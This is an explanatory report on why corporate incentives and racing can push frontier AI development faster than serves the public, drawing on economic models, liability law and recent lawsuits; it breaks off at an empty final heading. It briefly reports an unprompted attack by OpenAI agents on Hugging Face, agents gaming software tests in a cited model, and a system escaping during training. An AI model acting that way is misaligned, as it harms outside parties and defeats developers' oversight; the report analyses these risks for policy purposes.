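# Misalignment between corporate incentives and humanity's interests in frontier AI development

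## The argument and the concepts it rests on

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. According to a long-running argument in AI governance, these companies and the governments behind them can develop advanced AI faster and less carefully than is good for people in general, even when many of those involved would prefer a slower pace. Most of the concepts behind this argument are older than AI, and economists have long used them to explain why cities have smog and why managers waste shareholders' money.

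For years, this argument came mostly from academics and critics of the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Their stated reason was that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

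The argument has four steps:

1. A developer bears only part of the losses that come from going faster, and collects only part of the gains.
2. Rivalry penalises whoever slows down alone.
3. The people who would prefer a slower pace do not control the decision.
4. So the actual pace can exceed both what most participants want and what serves people in general.

Step 1 covers gains as well as losses, which limits what follows from it. If a company collects a fifth of the gains from each increase in speed and bears a fiftieth of the losses, it will stop accelerating only when the extra loss to everyone is ten times the extra gain, which is far too late. If the two fractions are swapped, it will stop when the extra loss is only a tenth of the extra gain, which is too early. A gap between private and social interests therefore doesn't show by itself that development is too fast. That also depends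 on whether the company's share of the losses is smaller than its share of the gains.

Step 2 is a claim about how much a developer or country would lose by slowing down. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formally modeled the underlying rivalry as an AI race, but the size of the real loss is an empirical question. Between countries, it may be smaller than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so a US slowdown would partly slow them too.

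Step 3 covers people in different positions. A voter or a shareholder has some authority over the decision but exercises it through others. An engineer who thinks the company is going too fast may have no authority over its pace. Signatures are weak evidence of how many such people there are. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the July signatories asked for the ability to brake and did not call for a stop or a pause. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking, though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

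### What the argument does not claim

The four steps do not require executives to be malicious. The Exame column *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026) asked why companies that call their own technology dangerous do not regulate themselves, and attributed this to the structure of incentives rather than to anyone's ethics. Executives face the same rivals whether or not they are sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf granted, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. He agreed that commercial racing is harmful but still objected to letting the industry police itself.

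Someone can also accept the argument and still think that AI is well worth building. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but in the same paragraph asked for a slower pace.

In this report, "misalignment" means a mismatch between a company's incentives and the interests of people outside it. AI researchers mostly use the word for a different problem, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Amodei uses it this way when he discusses a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other outside targets without being asked to.

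Either problem can occur without the other. A developer with ideal incentives could train a misaligned system by mistake, and a system that does exactly what its developer wants could still arrive before society has any way of coping with it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes a memo in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, made the related point that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But haste leaves less time to find and fix misaligned systems, so people who worry about one problem tend to worry about the other.

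### Three concepts from economics

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example, taken from a real recall, of a carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as customers. Customers who know about the brakes can punish the carmaker by buying another make, but pedestrians can't, so without a court or a regulator the carmaker has too little reason to count the harm to them. Externalities can also be good, as when a driver whose brakes work protects pedestrians without charging them. Step 1 is a claim about both kinds.

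A *collective-action problem* is a situation in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) challenged social scientists' usual assumption that a group with a common interest would act on it. He concluded that individual members of large groups generally would not find it worthwhile to bear the cost. For example, every driver in a city might gladly pay for a cleaner exhaust if that gave them clean air, but one driver's exhaust makes no noticeable difference, so each keeps the money and the smog stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also uses air pollution as an example, and gives it as a reason why societies pass laws that force people to pollute less.

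Olson's conclusion applies to large groups, unless coercion or some special inducement makes members contribute. He allowed that members of small groups may contribute without either. Smog involves millions of drivers, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each can notice and respond to how fast the others move. The smog example therefore does not automatically apply to AI, and one has to look at what each developer would gain or lose.

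A *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests when theirs differ and you cannot fully observe or control them. For example, a mechanic knows whether a car part needs replacing, but the owner doesn't, and the mechanic earns more by replacing it.

The standard treatment for companies is Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which analyses what happens when the people who run a firm do not own it. Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs: what the owners spend on watching the managers, what the managers spend on showing good faith, and any loss that remains despite both. Adam Smith had raised the same worry much earlier, in *The Wealth of Nations*, where he complained that company directors, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to watch over it as anxiously as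 partners watch over their own.

The idea applies well beyond companies. According to *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, the economist Stephen Ross had already presented the agency problem in 1972 as something general in society. Voters delegate to legislators and legislators delegate to officials, and at each link the person acting knows things that the person delegating does not. Applying the idea to step 3 requires some care, though. The dissenting engineer is not the chief executive's principal in any ordinary sense, so the engineer's complaint is about lacking authority, which better monitoring would not fix. Whether delegation speeds up development also depends on what the principals want. If shareholders want speed while managers would rather be careful, solving the principal-agent problem more effectively inside the company would make development faster.

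### Two firms, two speeds

Step 2 is easiest to examine with numbers. Suppose two firms each choose to develop slowly or fast, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs reflect everything a firm cares about, including any fear of disaster. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

In the first table, each firm gets 3 if both go slow and 1 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

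| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. If firm B goes slow, firm A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going slow. Going fast is better by 1 in both cases, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. B reasons identically, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would keep a promise to go slow, A would still prefer 4 to 3. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for going fast or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds, can change A's choice.

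The only difference in the second table is that going fast alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A firm might see it this way if it thought racing ahead of a cautious rival meant risking disaster for a lead it didn't much need.

| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B goes slow, going slow gives A 3 and going fast gives it 2. If B goes fast, going slow gives A 0 and going fast gives it 1. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race. If A assigns probability *p* to B going slow, then going slow is worth 3*p* to A, and going fast is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slow is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/2. At 60 percent confidence, A expects 1.8 from slow and 1.6 from fast,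 so it goes slow. At 40 percent, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, so A races, even though it would most prefer that both go slow.

Both firms going slow is therefore a stable outcome here, and so is both going fast. Two firms can be stuck in the bad outcome, going fast, just because each doubts that the other will go slow. A credible commitment, or an inspector both firms trust, might be enough to get them to slow down.

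Two firms that are racing could be in either game, because firms race in the first table and also in the second whenever confidence is low. Press accounts usually pick the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains the label by the fact that AI may be safer if everyone slows together, while a developer that slows alone risks defeat. But both points are true in both tables. The games differ in how a firm fares when it races and its rival holds back, compared with how it fares when both hold back. The columnist in Exame addresses this comparison and asserts that whoever departs from prudence gains an immediate advantage, which is plausible for market share but less obviously true for a firm that puts real weight on the chance of catastrophe.

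Neither table includes payoffs for the public. Suppose the two firms are petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, where "slow" means keeping the price up and "fast" means cutting it. The first table fits them quite well. They end up at 1 each and would want an enforceable agreement to keep prices up, but drivers are better off because the stations can't have one. Antitrust law exists in part to prevent such agreements, as Askell and colleagues note in discussing price wars. So even if every frontier developer sincerely wanted all of them to slow down, that would establish only the first half of step 4, which concerns what participants want. Establishing the second half requires adding up the effects on everyone else. The second half can also hold without the first, because a single developer with no rivals could choose the speed it likes best and still go too fast for the public's good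 if most of the losses fell on others.

### Three readings of "humanity's interests"

Working out what the public gains and loses requires some view of what is good for people in general. Humanity's interests could mean what people now want. They could also mean expected welfare, which is how well people's lives go, averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by their probability. This measure counts the benefits forgone by delay as a loss. Another interpretation puts the survival of future generations first.

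An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose there are three possible schedules for developing very advanced AI, and that people now living lose one unit of welfare for each year of delay, because diseases go uncured and poverty goes unrelieved. They would lose 100 units in a catastrophe that ended humanity.

| Schedule | Delay | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to people now living | Chance that humanity survives |
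|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | none | 10% | 10 | 90% |
| Moderate | 5 years | 3% | 5 + 3 = 8 | 97% |
| Slow | 20 years | 1% | 20 + 1 = 21 | 99% |

The moderate schedule is best for the welfare of people now living, who would lose more by waiting twenty years for a cure than they would gain from the last two percentage points of safety. But those two points matter more for the survival of future generations than anything the present generation gives up, so the slow schedule is best for that goal.

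The table cannot show which schedule people want, because that depends on what they believe. If most people think the fast schedule carries a 2 percent risk, they will expect to lose only 2 units from it and at least 5 from any delay, so they will want the fast schedule. They might want the slow schedule if they overestimated the danger or cared about something the table leaves out, such as keeping their jobs.

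There is a case for each reading. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how this technology is used, which is a reason to respect what people want even where they may be mistaken. Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei argues that most people underestimate how large AI's benefits could be, just as most underestimate its risks. If he is right about the benefits, one unit per year understates the harm of delay, and the welfare reading moves towards the fast schedule. Future generations cannot vote, sue or switch to another company, so they cannot put pressure on developers.

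Even the survival reading does not always favour the slowest schedule. If other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war, carried a 0.2 percent chance per year of ending humanity until advanced AI arrived and removed them, the slow schedule's chance of survival would fall to about 95 percent over twenty years, against 96 percent for the moderate one. The result also depends on who slows down. Amodei argues against stopping partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If careful developers waited twenty years and careless ones did not, the 1 percent in the bottom row would be much too low.

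## Gains and losses that developers do not count

Step 1 of the argument, that a developer bears only part of the losses and collects only part of the gains, can be written as two calculations, one for the firm and one for society:

- Going faster pays for the firm if *b* > Δ*p* × *l*, where *b* is the firm's own gain, Δ*p* is the added probability of a catastrophe, and *l* is what the firm itself would lose in one.
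- Going faster pays for society if *B* > Δ*p* × *L*, where *B* and *L* are the total gain and the total loss, including the firm's.

Suppose a speed-up would earn a firm $10 billion but raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The catastrophe would cost the firm $500 billion and society $50 trillion. The firm's expected loss is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so it goes ahead. Society's expected loss is $500 billion, and the firm has no need to find out whether the total gain exceeds that, as it must for the speed-up to be good for society.

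Here are three invented cases, in billions of dollars, each with one percentage point of added risk:

| Case | Firm's gain | Firm's expected loss | Total gain | Total expected loss | Firm's choice | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 200 | 500 | Go faster | Hold back |
| B | 10 | 5 | 800 | 500 | Go faster | Go faster |
| C | 4 | 5 | 800 | 500 | Hold back | Go faster |

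In case A, the firm leaves the world $300 billion worse off in expectation. In case C, it passes up something that would have left the world $300 billion better off, because its $4 billion share of the gain is less than its own expected loss. The firm bears 1 percent of the loss in both cases, but it collects 5 percent of the gain in case A and only 0.5 percent in case C.

Both loss figures are debatable. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) takes roughly $10 million as a typical value for an American life. At that value, $50 trillion covers five million deaths and no other damage, so it is much too low for human extinction. The firm's figure may also be too low. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A firm with that much at stake would expect to lose $14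 billion from one percentage point of risk, so it would turn down case A.

### Why the firm's loss has a ceiling

Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested. Once the company owes more in damages than everything it owns, it goes bankrupt, and any further harm costs it nothing. A firm with $500 billion in assets loses the same amount whether it does $600 billion of harm or $50 trillion.

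Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a defendant takes too little care and engages in risky activities too often. It also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the cover would pay for losses it could otherwise escape. Suppose the firm in the example could cut the risk by one percentage point by spending $20 billion on safety. Society's expected losses would fall by $500 billion, but the firm's would fall by only $5 billion, so the firm wouldn't spend the money.

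Many harms never lead to a developer paying damages, let alone going bankrupt. If scams written by AI cost 100 million people $50 each, they lose $5 billion in total, but hardly any victim loses enough to justify suing. If terrorists build a weapon with advice from several chatbots, the victims may be unable to show which company's model made the difference. If a catastrophe were bad enough, no court would be left to hear the case.

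Harm to others can also hurt a company outside the courts. In its registration statement for the listing, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring reputational damage, public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. This risk gives each developer some reason to avoid accidents. But a developer's accident would also hurt its rivals, and that is another loss the developer doesn't bear.

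Executives would also die in an extinction. Jones's model suggests that they should fear it more than most people do, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and lose more by dying. This discourages recklessness, but each executive is still counting only their own life, and perhaps their family's, out of eight billion.

### What outsiders gain

The same developer also doesn't get paid for most of the value it creates. A user who pays $20 a month for a chatbot may get hundreds of dollars' worth of help from it. Later innovators also benefit by building on the developer's work. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI built its business on it.

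In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had captured about 2.2 percent of the value of new technology since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices. If developers captured the same share of the gains from the speed-up in the example, a private gain of $10 billion would imply a total gain of about $455 billion, slightly less than the $500 billion society needs to break even. Society would break even if the share were 2 percent. If it were 1 percent, the total gain would be $1 trillion and going faster would clearly be right.

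I wouldn't want to be misunderstood as saying anything about AI with these figures.

Nordhaus's estimate averages over half a century of inventions of every kind, and a speed-up only brings forward benefits that would otherwise arrive later. Part of a developer's gain may also be a rival's loss. If $8 billion of the $10 billion came from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival, only $2 billion would reflect new value, and the same 2.2 percent share would imply a total gain of about $91 billion.

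### How much risk is worth taking

Even a planner who counted every gain and loss would have to decide how much risk to accept. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Under his rule, the society stops when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which here is 10.

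Jones estimates that a year of life in America is currently worth about 6 times average consumption, since the year is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. This multiple rises as people get richer, and it rises faster if they are more risk averse, meaning that extra consumption loses its appeal more quickly. With risk aversion of 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10, the point at which society should stop. This takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the stopping point drops to 5, which is below the current multiple, so society should never start. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures.

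His second model asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent improvement:

| Risk aversion | 10% yearly growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small gamble, because consumption can make people only so much better off. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In the model, halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

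With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if mortality halves. The acceptable risk rises in the second case because the model adds up the welfare of everyone alive, and lower mortality makes the population permanently larger. The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would be a reason for more caution.

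*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that the hazard, the probability per unit of time of a catastrophe if none has occurred yet, rises as consumption grows. If risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Nick Bostrom includes this possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considers only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Including future generations could change the best plan a great deal.

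These models show how much the right speed of AI development depends on whether AI would mostly make people richer or also keep them alive. They can't show that companies go too fast, because none of them includes a company.

### The case for adopting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find a reason for caution that does not depend on extinction or risk aversion. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

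A sector should adopt a technology once the extra output it would get now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. This expected loss falls over time, because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8 percent. So adoption should start with the least risky sectors and speed up as confidence grows.

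When a new technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up little of their total value.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the social damage. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company.

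The argument for waiting depends on the model's assumption that society learns about the danger whether or not it uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, and can stop using the technology when they find them, then they learn less and lose more by waiting. The model is also about adoption, but a frontier developer can create some dangers, such as a system that escapes during training, before any customer adopts the technology.

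### Too much investment, or too little

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) connects the economics to misalignment in the technical sense. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives his own views. In his model, firms buy computing capacity and give it to AI agents. The agents pursue the firm's profits, but also a score that the owner doesn't value. For example, an agent might pass a software test without writing software that works. Pinter calls the capacity spent on this score *diversion*. As total diversion across all agents rises, so does the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output.

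Each owner treats wages and the risk of a common loss as fixed, although all the owners together affect both. This creates three gaps, or wedges, between the private and the social return to investment:

- **Price wedge:** when all firms expand, they bid up wages. Useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more capacity than any single owner expected.
- **Incentive wedge:** a higher risk of loss makes profits worth less to the agents but leaves their test scores untouched, so they divert still more.
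- **Direct risk wedge:** the extra diversion makes the common loss more likely.

With one sector, all three wedges lead to too much investment, provided that agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. In Pinter's illustration, the market installs 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best. The wedges would disappear if owners could prevent diversion altogether, so the overinvestment in this model comes entirely from the agents' misalignment.

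With two sectors, the market can invest too little in one of them. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices, and consumers want the two together. More AI capacity in the device sector means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then have more reason to write working software. In Pinter's numerical example, the extra device capacity reduces diversion in the software sector by more than it increases diversion in the device sector, so people are better off. The effect disappears if consumers can easily substitute one product for the other.

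The numbers deserve little weight. Pinter chose the two-sector figures for illustration. For the one-sector model, he elicited parameter values from four language models, each of which assessed an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms three times. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. But Pinter acknowledges that low diversion was largely an input to the exercise, and two of the models' more adverse scenarios imply loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. The paper shows how markets could invest too much or too little, but does not establish which they are doing.

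### Making developers pay

Making developers liable for all the harm they cause would correct their incentives only if they also received more of the benefit, for instance through prizes or subsidies. If the firm in the example actually had to pay $50 trillion after a catastrophe, its expected loss would rise from $5 billion to $500 billion and it would turn down case A. But it would also turn down case B, where going faster is good for society, because it would bear all of the loss and still collect only $10 billion of the gain.

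Liability can also discourage useful work. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by about 35 percent when their suppliers faced a possible extension of product liability.

In any case, the firm doesn't have $50 trillion. Since courts cannot collect after a catastrophe, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

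Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $5 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of a minor accident that reveals the same danger and does $100 million of damage. If courts add $50 billion to the damages for the minor accident, an amount the firm can afford, the firm expects to pay an extra $5 billion and has a reason to take the catastrophe into account.

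Weil's proposal faces several objections. The award in this example is 500 times the actual damage, while the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have to persuade them to drop that requirement. A judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and if the estimate were ten times too high, the award would be too. Developers would have more reason to hide near misses. The scheme also does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

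#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would guarantee that victims get paid up to some limit. It could also reward safety, if insurers can identify careful developers and charge them less. But requiring the firm in the example to carry $100 billion of cover would barely change its incentives, since it already has $500 billion to lose. To change them much, the cover would have to far exceed the firm's assets.

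Insurers do not offer anything close to that. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic says in its registration statement, quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

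Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller risks. They had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new policies written for AI exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

#### Taxes on risk

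A tax collected before any catastrophe avoids the bankruptcy problem. The firm in the example ignores $49.5 trillion of the potential loss, so a tax of 1 percent of that, or $495 billion, would make it bear the full expected cost. Like full liability, the tax would block case B unless the government paid the firm for the benefits it creates for others.

The government would also have to know how much risk the speed-up adds. If it thought the speed-up added a tenth of a percentage point, it would charge about $50 billion instead. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies here. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

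A single tax rate for the whole economy may not be enough. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes that differ by sector can produce the best pattern of adoption, but uniform taxes generally can't. Where taxing sectors differently is impractical, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. In Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge on capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other, although charging both equally still does some good. Governments could also limit speed directly through licensing, which requires less precise pricing but still requires some judgment about the risk.

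### Suits against developers

Existing law makes developers liable for some harms. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage from defective software will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. In California, a defendant who developed an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Neither rule increases the amount a company is able to pay in damages.

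Several plaintiffs have therefore asked courts to stop development instead of waiting for damages. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. The court had not granted the injunction by mid-November.

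An injunction doesn't depend on what the defendant can pay, so it avoids the judgment-proof problem. But a court would still need some idea of how much risk further development adds. The plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's 2025 suggestion, cited in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, that AI development had a 25 percent chance of leading to disaster. That figure is an estimate of the total risk, and it can't show how much comes from one company's next model or how much would remain if these five companies stopped and others continued.

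State governments have brought narrower cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They are seeking financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. After Florida's motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and wanted to work with states on policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company".

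## How competing to be first speeds up development

The tables in which firms A and B chose to go slow or fast used made-up payoffs. Several economists and philosophers have tried to derive such payoffs from more basic facts, such as what the winner gets, how much a firm loses from a month's delay, and how much rushing adds to the danger. In their models, rivals generally go faster or take less care than they would if they decided together. The models differ on whether knowing more about each other's work helps, and on what happens when one rival holds back.

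### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

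A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team with safety level *s* lowers that level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises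 to 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

A higher µ makes skill count for more relative to haste, so teams gain less by skimping. With µ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
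| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them predictably make things worse, but the effect of information is less obvious. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the lead is 0.3 and hostility (*e*) is 1, the strongest team's safety level can be no higher than 0.3, because above that the runner-up could win by skimping on safety and would find it worth the risk.

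More information and more teams don't always make the race more dangerous. When hostility is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to skimp on safety. For example, with the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and hostility (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

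The model assumes that safety work always reduces a team's progress. But some safety work also makes a product better, and a team would do that work even in a race. The model also doesn't include time. It represents haste only as missing precautions, so we can't use it to calculate how many months a race saves.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm has one budget for speed and safety, so spending more on building AGI sooner leaves less for making it safe.

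When more firms share the same pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A firm with no rivals will be first however slowly it goes, so it spends on speed only to get the benefits earlier. A firm with nine rivals also spends on speed to beat them, and its safety work will probably make no difference, because one of them will probably build AGI first.

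The model also has a critical market size, above which reaching AGI has negative expected value even for the firm that does it, yet all the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that each firm races because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it had taken part.

Suppose a firm would gain $100 billion by reaching AGI first and safely, and lose $500 billion in a catastrophe, which has a 25 percent chance of happening whoever gets there first. The expected value of winning is $75 billion − $125 billion = −$50 billion, but if a rival wins, it is −$125 billion. So the firm races, even though every firm would be better off if nobody reached AGI. The firm would withdraw if that would end the race, so this reasoning applies only when it can't stop the others.

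*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes the race between firms using real options theory, which puts a value on being able to invest later. Waiting is normally valuable because a firm can learn more before it commits. But if a rival might take the whole prize in the meantime, waiting can be worth less than rushing, even when rushing has a negative expected value. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region".

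The same paper argues that the threat of a shared catastrophe, however large, would not make everyone hold back, because a firm that refrains from building AGI may suffer the catastrophe anyway if a rival builds it. Nuclear deterrence is supposed to work differently, since a country that refrains from a nuclear attack avoids the retaliation that its attack would bring.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. With few firms, some of the extra resources can go to safety and reduce the danger. When the industry is above the critical size, extra resources increase the danger. So in an industry with few firms, limiting computing power could delay AGI but make it less safe.

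Their model offers one explanation for why executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may want common limits because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Even a chief executive who cared only about profit could sincerely want such limits.

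### What a month of delay is worth

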